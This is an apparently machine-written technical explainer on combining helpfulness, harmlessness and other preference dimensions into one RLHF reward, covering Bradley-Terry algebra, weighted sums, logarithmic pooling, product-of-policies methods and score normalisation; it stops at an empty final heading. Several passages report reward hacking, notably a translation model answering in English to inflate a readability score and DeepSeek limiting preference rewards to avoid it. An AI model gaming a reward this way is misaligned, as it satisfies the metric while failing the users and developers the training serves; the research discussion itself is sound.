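# Combining several preference dimensions into one reward model for RLHF

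## Reward models, Bradley-Terry preferences and the places where merging can happen

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a basic pipeline with three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

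A reward model gives each response to a prompt a single score, but people judge responses on several dimensions, or criteria. For example, clear instructions for making a poison are helpful to the person who asked, but they are also harmful. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal et al., 2024) uses one set of human comparisons for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The reinforcement-learning step still needs one number per response, so the dimensions have to merge somewhere between the human judgement and the final training run.

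### From pairwise judgements to a score

Annotators usually see a prompt and two responses and pick the better one, because people find that much easier than giving calibrated marks. To get from picks to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a positive strength, and the probability that response a beats response b is a's share of their combined strength. With the strength written as exp(r), where r is the score, this becomes

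P(a over b | x) = exp(r(x,a)) / (exp(r(x,a)) + exp(r(x,b))) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)).

Here x is the prompt and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%. The inverse of σ is logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), which gives the log-odds of a probability p. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds that a beats b are exactly r(x,a) − r(x,b), so scores are in units of log-odds.

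Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry formula in 1928 for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen ways to derive it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives a derivation that suits language models. It assumes that every response has a fixed true utility, that each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's utility, and that the annotator picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the choices of a randomly drawn annotator obey Bradley-Terry. If it follows a normal distribution, the result is Thurstone's model, which Hamilton and colleagues note usually fits data almost equally well. The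 choice between the two models hardly matters for a single dimension, but it matters more for merging because the log-odds algebra below relies on the logistic version.

Training works by maximum likelihood. The developer takes a language model and adds a small linear layer that converts its last internal state into one number. The model scores the chosen response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻, and the loss for that pair is the negative log-likelihood of the annotator's choice:

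loss = −log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)).

The loss is about 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. The magnitude of the loss's slope with respect to the score gap equals the probability that the model assigns to the rejected response being preferred, so pairs that the model already orders correctly with high confidence have little effect on further training.

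In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses give about N/2 comparisons. Sun and colleagues contrast this with public chatbot leaderboards, where 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons. With so few comparisons, a reward model can't score a response from its own record of wins and losses. It has to infer the score from the text, by generalising from other responses with similar features.

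### Only differences within a prompt have meaning

Add any function of the prompt, C(x), to every score. The gap between two responses to the same prompt is then

(r(x,a) + C(x)) − (r(x,b) + C(x)) = r(x,a) − r(x,b),

so no preference probability changes, and neither does the loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only in this way. Same-prompt comparisons cannot tell equivalent functions apart, however many of them there are. A response that scores 4 on one prompt need not be better than a response that scores 2 on another, because the two prompts may carry different constants. (Comparisons across prompts, which Sun and colleagues recommend for other reasons, would in principle tie the constants together.)

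Each dimension's reward model has its own unknown constant C(x). A weighted sum of scores combines these into one new constant, which again cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The constants generally don't cancel after a nonlinear transformation, as Wang and colleagues point out, so the merged reward depends on values that the preference data don't determine. Suppose two responses score 3 and 1, and a developer uses σ to map the scores into the range from 0 to 1 before merging. The gap becomes 0.95 − 0.73 = 0.22. Subtracting 3 from both original scores leaves the preference model unchanged, but the gap after applying σ is then 0.50 − 0.12 = 0.38.

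### How the score trains the policy

In reinforcement learning the language model is a policy, written π(y|x): the probability of giving response y to prompt x. Write π0 for the policy at the start of this stage. The standard objective is to choose π to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π0),

where the expectation is over prompts and over the responses that π produces. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π0), is the average of log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) over responses drawn from π; it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. A larger β keeps the trained policy closer to its start. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for wanting this: the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

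This problem has an exact solution. For one prompt, define

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective and collecting terms turns it into

−β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x).

The second term does not depend on π. The first is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. The ideal trained policy is therefore π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), which is the starting model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its score divided by β.

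The formula is easier to read as a ratio between two responses:

π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) = (π0(a|x) / π0(b|x)) × exp((r(x,a) − r(x,b))/β).

A score advantage of 4 multiplies the odds of a against b by about 55 when β = 1, and by about 2.7 when β = 4. The prompt constant cancels here too, so it is harmless in both stages as long as the scores aren't transformed nonlinearly in between. The sizes of the gaps between scores do matter. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, and stretching some gaps more than others produces a different policy even if the ranking of responses stays the same.

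Notation differs between papers. Wang and colleagues write γ for β, while Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, multiply the penalty by β^(−1), so a larger β there means a weaker pull towards the starting model.

### Representable, faithful, order-consistent

"Consistent with Bradley-Terry" can mean several things, and a merged signal may satisfy one of them and fail another.

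Pairwise probabilities are *representable* if a single score reproduces all of them exactly through the Bradley-Terry formula. Formally, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, require a score r such that P(a over b | x) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)) for every prompt and every pair that can occur in the data. Representability depends only on the probabilities, not on whether anyone actually holds those preferences.

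A merged score is *faithful* if its Bradley-Terry probabilities match people's overall choices. If 70% of annotators prefer *a* to *b* once they have weighed everything they care about, a faithful score is higher for *a* than for *b* by logit(0.7), about 0.85.

A merged score is *order-consistent* if it ranks responses as the target preferences do, even if it implies different preference probabilities. Sun and colleagues introduce the idea and argue that this property is enough for a reward model, because any increasing function of the true reward picks out the same best response. (Their condition also covers pairs from different prompts, but here it applies only within a prompt.) The argument is sound for best-of-N sampling, where a system generates several answers and keeps the one that scores highest. It does not hold for the KL-penalised objective, whose optimum depends on the size of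 the reward differences between responses.

Faithfulness is the most demanding of these properties. A faithful score is always order-consistent with people's overall choices, and it can exist only if those choices are representable. Neither order-consistency nor representability implies faithfulness. A score that tracks helpfulness and ignores harm yields representable probabilities, but they are unfaithful to the choices of anyone who cares about harm. Tripling every score in a faithful reward model preserves the ranking but makes the probabilities far too extreme.

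### The additivity test

Representability has a simple test. Suppose a score exists. Then for any three responses to one prompt,

logit P(a over b) + logit P(b over c) = (r(a) − r(b)) + (r(b) − r(c)) = r(a) − r(c) = logit P(a over c).

Bradley-Terry requires log-odds to add along a chain. Conversely, if they add along every chain and every pair has a probability strictly between 0 and 1, the preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model. To show this, we can choose any response o as an anchor and define r(y) = logit P(y over o), with r(o) = 0. Swapping the two responses in a pair flips the sign of the log-odds, so logit P(o over b) = −r(b). Adding the log-odds along the chain from a through o to b then gives logit P(a over b) = r(a) − r(b), which is Bradley-Terry. Such a score therefore exists exactly when the log-odds add for every triple of responses, and a single failing triple is enough to rule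 it out.

Hamilton and colleagues trace this condition to I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1955 as a natural requirement on odds. They also list an equivalent form without logarithms, in which the cycle "a beats b, b beats c, c beats a" must be exactly as probable as its reverse. Pukdee and colleagues state the same property as a ratio, where the odds of a against b must equal h(x,a)/h(x,b) for some positive function h, which is exp(r).

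Preferences can have a clear ranking and still not fit a Bradley-Terry model. Suppose a beats b 70% of the time, b beats c 70% of the time, and a beats c 70% of the time. The ranking is plainly a, b, c, and it is easy to write down a score that gives this order. But no score reproduces all three probabilities under Bradley-Terry, because the odds along the chain are 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, which requires a to beat c about 84% of the time. Training will not reveal this mismatch. Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimising the usual loss finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. If the three pairs here are equally common, the fitted probabilities are roughly 64%, 64% and 76%, instead of the true 70% for each.

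The test can fail only with three or more responses to the same prompt, because any single probability matches some score difference. Ordinary preference data, with one comparison per response, contain no such triples, so raw human labels are hard to check this way without collecting extra comparisons. If a developer computes merged probabilities by formula from trained models, the test requires only arithmetic.

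Pukdee and colleagues show that preferences are always representable if, given the prompt, the preferred response is drawn from one distribution and the rejected response is drawn independently from another. The score is then the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities. A team that produces synthetic comparisons with a "good" generator and a "bad" generator therefore gets representable preferences on each dimension. This guarantee does not extend to a mixture of two such datasets, because mixing generally breaks the independence.

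### Where the dimensions can merge

Merging can first happen in the annotator's head. An annotator asked which response is better overall weighs helpfulness against harm and accuracy privately, then reports only the verdict. This captures the overall choice directly, which is what a faithful score should match, but it leaves no record of the weights, and changing them later requires new annotation. Some merging by formula still happens, because annotators disagree and the loss has to reconcile their choices. Halpern and colleagues describe the ideal case of unlimited comparisons and an unrestricted score for each response, in which the fitted reward ranks responses by their average probability of beating a randomly drawn alternative. This is the voting rule known as the Borda count, and its ranking can depend on which alternatives were in the pool.

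Merging can instead happen in the labels. Annotators, or another model, judge each pair separately on each dimension, and a rule combines the verdicts into one label before reward model training begins. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems take a majority vote among annotators and discard the margin. Applied to three dimensions, the same rule would record that a response won on two of them, but not how narrowly it won on those or how badly it lost on the third. Developers can also put the comparisons for different dimensions into one training set without resolving the conflicts. If each pair gets its label from a dimension picked at random, the reward model in effect fits preference probabilities averaged across the dimensions.

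In score-level merging, developers train one reward model per dimension and combine the scores that each response receives. Wang and colleagues start this way, training a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model on separate Anthropic datasets of 44,000 and 42,000 comparisons. They use half of each training set for the reward model and the other half for the later alignment step. The combined score is a single number that the KL-penalised objective can use directly, and developers can change the balance between dimensions without new labels. However, the models' scores must be comparable in scale, which separate training does not ensure.

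In probability-level merging, developers take each pair of responses and combine the probability that the first wins on helpfulness with the probability that it wins on harmlessness into a single probability. This is attractive because probabilities have a shared range and an obvious meaning. However, the result is a table of probabilities for pairs, with no score for any individual response. The additivity test determines whether there are scores that reproduce the table exactly.

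Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, compare score merging with probability merging for annotators who disagree. They combine either the annotators' individual reward models or the probabilities that the annotators assign to a menu of answers. They show that their rules for the two cases are equivalent under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to choices among several responses. This equivalence holds between rules designed to match, whereas plain averages of scores and of pairwise probabilities generally lead to different rewards. The algebra is the same whether the dimensions are criteria or groups of people, but the ethical questions differ because giving a group little weight may wrong its members, a concern that doesn't arise with criteria.

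One small example will serve for comparing the rules. Three responses to the same prompt have scores from a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model, in that order:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

A scores high on both helpfulness and harmlessness. B is as harmless as A but no more helpful than C, whose scores are defined as zero on both scales.

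## Adding the scores: what a weighted sum assumes and why it stays Bradley-Terry

The usual merging rule gives each dimension a weight and adds up the weighted scores:

R(x,y) = w₁r₁(x,y) + … + wₙrₙ(x,y) = Σ wᵢrᵢ(x,y).

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, note that most work on RLHF with several objectives takes this route.

R gives each response one number, so σ(R(x,a) − R(x,b)) defines Bradley-Terry probabilities for every pair, whatever the weights. These probabilities are representable by construction. The weights need not sum to one, and a developer can even make one negative, for instance to discourage length. To see how the merged probabilities relate to the separate dimensions, write Pᵢ for the preference probability on dimension i and expand the difference (leaving out the prompt x):

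logit P(a over b) = R(a) − R(b) = Σ wᵢ(rᵢ(a) − rᵢ(b)) = Σ wᵢ logit Pᵢ(a over b).

The merged log-odds are the weighted sum of the dimensions' log-odds.

### The same answer from the probabilities

Now suppose a developer starts from the pairwise probabilities and never looks at the scores. Exponentiating both sides of the last equation gives the merged odds as a product:

P / (1 − P) = Π (Pᵢ / (1 − Pᵢ))^wᵢ.

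Solving for P gives

P = Π Pᵢ^wᵢ / (Π Pᵢ^wᵢ + Π (1 − Pᵢ)^wᵢ).

When the weights sum to one, the weighted sum is equivalent to geometric pooling. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) defines the same rule for combining forecasts and calls it logarithmic pooling. The rule takes the weighted geometric mean of the forecasters' probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results so that they add to one. A pairwise preference is a forecast with two outcomes, so averaging the scores gives the same result as geometrically pooling each pair's probabilities.

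With weights of one half, the merged scores in the running example are 4 for response A, 2 for B and 0 for C.

| Pair | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Merged score gap | Merged probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.982 | 0.500 | 2 | 0.881 |
| B over C | 0.500 | 0.982 | 2 | 0.881 |
| A over C | 0.982 | 0.982 | 4 | 0.982 |

The pooling formula gives the same numbers. For A over B, √(0.982 × 0.5) = 0.701 and √(0.018 × 0.5) = 0.095, so the pooled probability is 0.701/(0.701 + 0.095) = 0.881. The additivity test also holds, because the log-odds along the chain add up to 2 + 2 = 4, which is the log-odds of A over C.

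This works for any weights because each dimension's log-odds add along a chain, and a weighted sum of additive quantities is additive. It can fail if a dimension's probabilities come from a model that compares two responses directly, without scoring them, because those log-odds may not add. In the earlier example, where a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, each 70% of the time, the log-odds along the chain sum to 0.85 more than the direct log-odds. If that dimension gets a weight of one half and the others are all additive, the pooled log-odds miss additivity by 0.42.

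### The kind of judgement that the sum describes

A weighted sum can give valid Bradley-Terry probabilities that still don't match people's overall choices. The probabilities are accurate only if people make those choices in a particular way.

Suppose a rater combines the criteria into a weighted sum R for each response, then compares the two totals with a single standard logistic error in their difference. The rater's overall choices then follow Bradley-Terry with R as the score, just as they would for a single dimension, so the weighted sum models these choices exactly.

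The ratios of the weights determine how much harmlessness is worth one unit of helpfulness, and their total determines how decisive the overall judgement is. Response A beats C by 4 on both dimensions, so raters prefer it 98.2% of the time on each. If the weights sum to one, raters also prefer it 98.2% of the time overall. If each weight is one, the overall figure is 99.97%. Comparisons on the separate dimensions cannot determine which total is right, so developers need overall judgements, to which they can fit the weights.

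Now let the errors enter earlier. The rater misjudges the helpfulness gap and the harmlessness gap separately, with an independent standard logistic error on each, and then averages the two perceived gaps without any further mistake. Each dimension taken alone still obeys Bradley-Terry. The overall choice does not, because the sum of two independent logistic errors is not logistic. If s is the sum of the two true score gaps and k = e^s, integrating over the errors gives

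P(a over b) = k(k − 1 − s) / (k − 1)².

For A over B and for B over C, s is 4, the probability is 0.943 and the log-odds are 2.80. For A over C, s is 8, the probability is 0.998 and the log-odds are 6.05. Under Bradley-Terry, log-odds add, so the log-odds for A over C would have to be 5.60, and no set of scores for A, B and C can reproduce all three probabilities.

Additivity fails only slightly in this case, since log-odds of 5.60 correspond to 99.6% and the rater's actual figure is 99.8%. The error in scale is larger. The equal-weight sum predicts that A beats B 88% of the time, but this rater prefers A 94% of the time because independent errors partly cancel when the rater averages them. Multiplying R by 1.4 would correct most of the error. The ranking is correct even without this correction, because the combined error is symmetric around zero and the response with the higher weighted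 sum therefore wins more than half the time. The sum is thus order-consistent under either account, but it matches the rater's preference probabilities only under the account with a single error.

When many criteria have similar weight, their combined error approaches a normal distribution, so the overall choices approach Thurstone's model. A rater who picks one criterion at random and judges by that alone departs much further from the weighted sum, because the overall choice probabilities are then an average of the probabilities for each criterion.

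### Averaging the log-odds or adding them

Weights of one half average the two dimensions' log-odds, while weights of one add them, which multiplies the odds. The literature on combining forecasts clearly explains when each is right.

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, treats log-odds as units of evidence. By Bayes' rule, a forecaster's log-odds equal the prior log-odds plus a term for the strength of the evidence they have seen. If two forecasters saw the same evidence, averaging their log-odds correctly counts it once. If they saw different evidence, the average is too close to the prior, and something closer to a sum is appropriate.

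Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give exact conditions for multiplying the odds. Both probabilities must be calibrated, both must start from a prior of one half, and the two pieces of evidence must be independent once the true answer is given. Two reports of 0.8 then have odds of 4 to 1 each, and combine to 16 to 1, or 0.94. Averaging the log-odds would leave the answer at 0.8. When the prior is not one half, each report already contains the prior odds, so the product counts them twice and one copy has to come out again. (For response pairs, shuffling which response comes first makes one half the natural prior.)

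Partial overlap calls for something in between. Neyman's example is a coin whose chance of heads is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Two forecasters have each seen one flip come up heads, and each gives tomorrow's flip a 2/3 chance of heads. The right combined forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 3/4 if they saw different flips. Multiplying the odds would give 4/5, which is too high even for different flips, because both flips are evidence about the same unknown bias and so are not independent given tomorrow's result. Neyman reports that giving each of m forecasters a weight of 2/m has done well on real forecasting data, which makes the total weight 2 instead of 1 or m.

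Two reward models trained on the same helpfulness labels mostly repeat each other, so a developer should average their scores. If one model judges whether an answer is correct by checking its citations and another by running its code, their evidence may be close to independent, and adding the scores makes more sense. Overconfidence is a reason to average even when the models are independent. Tammet and colleagues show that averaging is exactly right for two independent sources that each report twice the log-odds that their evidence justifies.

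Helpfulness and harmlessness do not fit this picture well, because they are separate things that people want rather than two clues to one hidden fact. The weights represent how much people want each one. In the running example, A and B are equally harmless, so adding the scores keeps the probability that A is preferred at 0.982, the value for helpfulness alone, while averaging them lowers it to 0.881. Which probability is accurate depends on how consistently people choose the more helpful of two equally harmless responses. A developer can measure this by collecting overall judgements on such pairs.

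With equal weights, the full sum over n dimensions is n times the average, so both rules put every pair in the same order and ranking accuracy can't help choose between them. They differ only on measures that depend on the probabilities.

For the trained policy, adding the scores instead of averaging them has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty, because scaling up every score is equivalent to lowering β. Adding two scores with β = 0.2 therefore has the same optimum as averaging them with β = 0.1.

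That difference matters if the developer leaves β unchanged. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) illustrate the effect of multiplying the reward by a factor λ. They ask Zephyr-7b, an open chat model, for help making a fake credit card, and approximate each value of λ during generation instead of retraining. At λ = 0 the model gives instructions, and at λ = 1 it advises strongly against the idea. At λ = 10 it still objects, but the text starts to become incoherent. Switching from averaging ten dimensions to adding them multiplies the reward by ten, the same change as going from λ = 1 to λ = 10.

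Some methods are unaffected when every reward is multiplied by the same positive factor. Best-of-N sampling uses only the ranking of the answers, which stays the same. In its original form, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of answers to the same prompt, which cancels the factor before training.

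### The trained policy is a product of policies

The same algebra describes the policy that comes out at the end. Suppose that a developer trains one policy per dimension, all from the same starting model and with the same β. The ideal result for dimension i is πᵢ ∝ π0 exp(rᵢ/β). Raise each policy to the power of its weight and multiply:

Π πᵢ^wᵢ ∝ π0^(Σwᵢ) × exp(Σ wᵢrᵢ/β).

If the weights sum to one, the right-hand side is π0 exp(R/β), the optimum for the merged reward. The policy trained on a weighted sum is therefore the normalised weighted geometric mean of the single-dimension policies.

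In the running example, suppose β = 1 and the starting model gives A, B and C a probability of one third each. Training on helpfulness alone gives probabilities of 0.965, 0.018 and 0.018, and training on harmlessness alone gives 0.496, 0.496 and 0.009. The normalised geometric mean of these two distributions is 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, which is exactly what training on the merged scores 4, 2 and 0 would produce.

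If the weights sum to a total W other than 1, the product needs a correction factor of π0^(1−W). For two dimensions, each with weight 1, the optimum is proportional to π1π2/π0. Both policies include the starting model π0 as a factor, so their product counts it twice and the developer has to divide by it once, just as a forecaster who multiplies two posterior odds has to divide out the duplicate prior.

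*Mixing Preference Optimization* (MPO; Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) builds on this identity. It trains a separate policy for each dimension and then combines the policies by the product formula, with no reinforcement learning on a merged reward. The developer can fix the weights in advance. Otherwise, an algorithm searches for the weights that give the worst-served dimension the best result. It starts from equal weights, samples responses from the starting model, and adjusts the weights to minimise the average log of the product's normalising constant.

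They tested this version on Qwen 2.5-7B with three dimensions, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to compare each trained model's answers with the starting model's. At β = 0.5, the mixed policy won 54.9% of comparisons on helpfulness, 53.1% on harmlessness and 57.1% on humour. Reward Soups, which averages the models' parameters instead of their probabilities, won 50.0% on its weakest dimension, and reinforcement learning aimed at the worst-served dimension won 46.1% on its weakest. Leaving out any one of the three policies lowered the reward on that policy's dimension below the starting model's level.

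At β = 0.1, the mixed policy's weakest result was 46.3%, less than two points ahead of the two alternatives. All three methods lost to the starting model on helpfulness. The identity shows how to reach the optimum of a weighted sum with little compute, but it does not ensure that the single-dimension policies are good. The method also has to keep all of those policies in memory.

Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO), which Zhou and colleagues introduced, reaches the same optimum by another route and ends with a single policy. It extends Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a policy straight from comparisons by reading a reward off the policy's own probabilities. For the merged reward, the KL-penalised optimum gives

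R(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

MODPO trains on the comparisons for one dimension, k, and takes ready-made reward models for the others. Since R = wₖrₖ + (the other weighted scores), the score on dimension k is rₖ = (R − the other weighted scores)/wₖ. Substituting this into Bradley-Terry makes the prompt constant cancel:

Pₖ(a over b) = σ((g − m)/wₖ).

Here g is the difference in β log(π/π0) between a and b, and m is the difference in the other weighted scores. The developer fits the policy by maximum likelihood, as in ordinary reward modelling.

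In the running example, suppose the training comparisons concern harmlessness. Raters split evenly between A and B, so (g − m)/wₖ must be zero for the model to fit the labels. The helpfulness gap of 4 has a weight of one half, so m is 2 and g must also be 2. The policy therefore learns to favour A by 2, the merged score gap, even though the harmlessness labels favour neither response.

Zhou and colleagues report that, on safety and long-form question answering, MODPO matched or beat reinforcement learning on the summed reward with a third of the computation. The developer still has to train a new policy for every set of weights, and wₖ cannot be zero. With Mixing Preference Optimization, the developer can change the weights without retraining the policies, but needs all of them to generate text.

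Both derivations assume that training reaches the optimum. The product formula applies to whole responses, but language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) analyses the same product as a way to combine policies during generation. Taking the geometric mean of the policies' next-token probabilities at each step gives a different distribution. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, show that the exact next-token probabilities also depend on every possible continuation.

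Their example combines an expert policy, weighted 0.9, with a policy that chooses uniformly between two tokens, weighted 0.1. The expert picks the correct first token 99% of the time. Its continuations are predictable after the correct token and random after the wrong one. Raising probabilities to a power below one favours probability spread over many continuations, and this advantage compounds with length. With these numbers, the exact product gives the wrong first token the higher probability once responses reach 68 tokens, although it still ranks complete responses as the expert does. Step-by-step averaging would give the correct first token a probability of about 98%. This shortcut can therefore differ a good deal from the policy implied by the summed reward, but it is not necessarily worse.

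### What developers report doing

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the reward for its reasoning model R1 in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025). In the second stage of reinforcement learning it is a plain sum:

Reward = Reward(reasoning) + Reward(general) + Reward(language).

The reasoning term comes from rules that check answers in mathematics, coding and logic. The general term is a reward model's score plus a reward for correct formatting, and the language term is the share of words in the target language. The formula has no numerical weights, so a term with a wider range of scores counts for more unless the terms are put on a common scale.

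This sum never includes both a helpfulness score and a safety score for the same response. DeepSeek assigned each general prompt to either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, and the response received only the matching reward. This avoids having to choose a weight between the two, but it also means that a needless refusal of a prompt in the safety set isn't penalized for being unhelpful. The two scores would also have been awkward to add, because DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs and the safety model on single responses labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

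*MENLO* (2025) publishes the point values for a model that grades the quality of other models' responses in 47 languages. The model grades two responses at a time. It earns 1 point for each grade that matches the human one and 0.5 for each grade one step off, plus 1 point if it puts the two responses in the right order. It loses 1 point for a missing or invalid grade and 0.2 for bad formatting. These values reflect a judgement about what matters, since two near misses in the right order earn 2 points, while one exact grade and one near miss that wrongly produce a tie earn only 1.5.

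By 2026 some developers had moved the merging from rewards to policies. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline that trains more than ten specialist models, each with its own reward signals, and then trains one student model on its own outputs to minimise

Σ wᵢ KL(π ‖ πᵢ),

where πᵢ is a specialist. This replaced a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed rewards. The result is still a weighted sum in disguise. As *Distill What You Trust* (2026) sets out, the weighted sum of divergences equals a single divergence from the specialists' normalised geometric mean, plus a constant. If the specialists were ideal KL-penalised policies with a common start and a common β, the student's target would be the policy for the weighted sum of their rewards. DeepSeek's specialists need not meet those conditions, and the report says only that the weights typically reflect each specialist's relative importance.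 It also describes the student as learning from whichever specialist suits the task, which fits weights that vary by prompt better than fixed ones.

Di and colleagues prove that in a geometric mean of policies, one policy with a small weight can drive the probability of a correct response towards zero by giving it a low enough probability. This weakness matters more with many specialists. For a choice between two responses, an expert that is 99% confident and has a weight of 0.9 contributes log-odds of 4.1. A second policy with a weight of 0.1 can cancel this if its log-odds before weighting are −41. That is extreme for a human preference, but two policies' probabilities for a response of several hundred tokens can easily differ by this much. Summed rewards have the same weakness if scores are unbounded, since a large enough deficit on one dimension outweighs everything else. The reverse,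 when a high score makes up for a low one, is called compensation.

*Motif 3* (2026) trains seven specialists and sends each example only to the one for its domain. In the formula above, this means that for each prompt one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

The *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech model whose developers replaced three separate rewards with one model of human preference. The speech model's predecessor had combined rewards for accurate transcription, speech quality and similarity to the speaker's voice. The developers found that each of these either penalised expressive speech or could not detect it, so no choice of weights could have rewarded it properly. The preference model receives the script and the reference recordings, so it can still take accuracy and voice into account. Listeners now weigh these qualities when they judge the speech, and the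 developers cannot adjust the weighting without new judgements.

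## Putting the scores on a common scale before merging

A weighted sum gives each dimension its intended influence only if the scores have comparable spreads. Suppose that, among responses to the same prompt, helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 1 and harmlessness scores have a standard deviation of 4. One response is 1.5 points better than another on helpfulness and 2 points worse on harmlessness. The equal-weight average of the raw gaps is (1.5 − 2)/2 = −0.25, which favours the second response. If the developer first divides each gap by its dimension's standard deviation, the average is (1.5/1 − 2/4)/2 = +0.5, which favours the first.

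To see the hidden weighting, write sᵢ for the standard deviation on dimension i and rearrange the sum:

Σ wᵢrᵢ = Σ (wᵢsᵢ) × (rᵢ/sᵢ).

The effective weight on a standardised score is wᵢsᵢ, so equal nominal weights favour harmlessness by 4 to 1 here. *ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson et al., 2026) proves that normalising the rewards after adding them does not correct this imbalance. Normalising the sum divides every term by the same factor, so a requested ratio of w₁ to w₂ still becomes w₁s₁ to w₂s₂.

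In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Readability had the larger spread in their training curves. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B on the plain sum with GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. In one case, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English, which earned 0.99 for readability.

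### Where differences in scale come from

The prompt constants C(x) cancel in a weighted sum but can change the result under a nonlinear rule, and they can also distort the standardisation. Suppose harmlessness scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, while the constants have a standard deviation of 3.9 across prompts. The standard deviation pooled over all prompts is then √(1 + 3.9²) ≈ 4. A developer who divides by this pooled value shrinks every harmlessness gap to about a quarter of its size because of constants that the preference data do not determine. In the example above, this would wrongly change −0.25 to +0.5. The standard deviation should therefore be calculated from score differences within prompts.

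Raters may also judge one dimension more consistently than another. Sun and colleagues model a rater who picks the truly better response with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the true gap and β is the rater's ability, not the strength of the KL penalty. A Bradley-Terry model trained on these choices learns scores β times as large as the true utilities. When the true gap is 1, raters with β = 1 pick the better response 73% of the time and raters with β = 4 pick it 98% of the time, so the learned gaps are 1 and 4. A dimension with larger learned gaps isn't necessarily more important, because people may agree almost perfectly on which answer is shorter but care very little about length.

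A wide spread can equally mean that the responses really differ a lot. Sun and colleagues show that if true utilities are normally distributed, the share of correct labels depends only on β times their standard deviation. The share is 67.5% when this product is 1 and 77.8% when it is 2. We therefore can't tell from agreement rates alone whether the raters are sharp or the responses vary a lot.

Training can make a reward model overconfident and inflate its scores, independently of the raters. Once the model orders every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss on every pair. For example, doubling the gap between two scores from 2 to 4 reduces the loss from 0.13 to 0.02. A model that trains for longer, or that can memorise more of its data, may therefore end up with larger scores without ranking responses any better.

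The scores may also be different kinds of numbers. A Bradley-Terry score is in log-odds, a star rating runs from 1 to 5, and a safety classifier outputs a probability. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) addresses this problem for image generation. It combines a Bradley-Terry preference score with a 0-or-1 checklist of whether the image matches the request, and reports that simply adding the two often performed poorly and was extremely hard to tune. Converting a classifier's probability to log-odds doesn't fully solve the problem. Two responses with 99.9% and 99% probabilities of being safe differ by 2.3 in log-odds. A Bradley-Terry gap of that size would mean raters prefer the first response 91% of the time, although they may see no difference between the two.

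### Centring, rescaling and fitting a temperature

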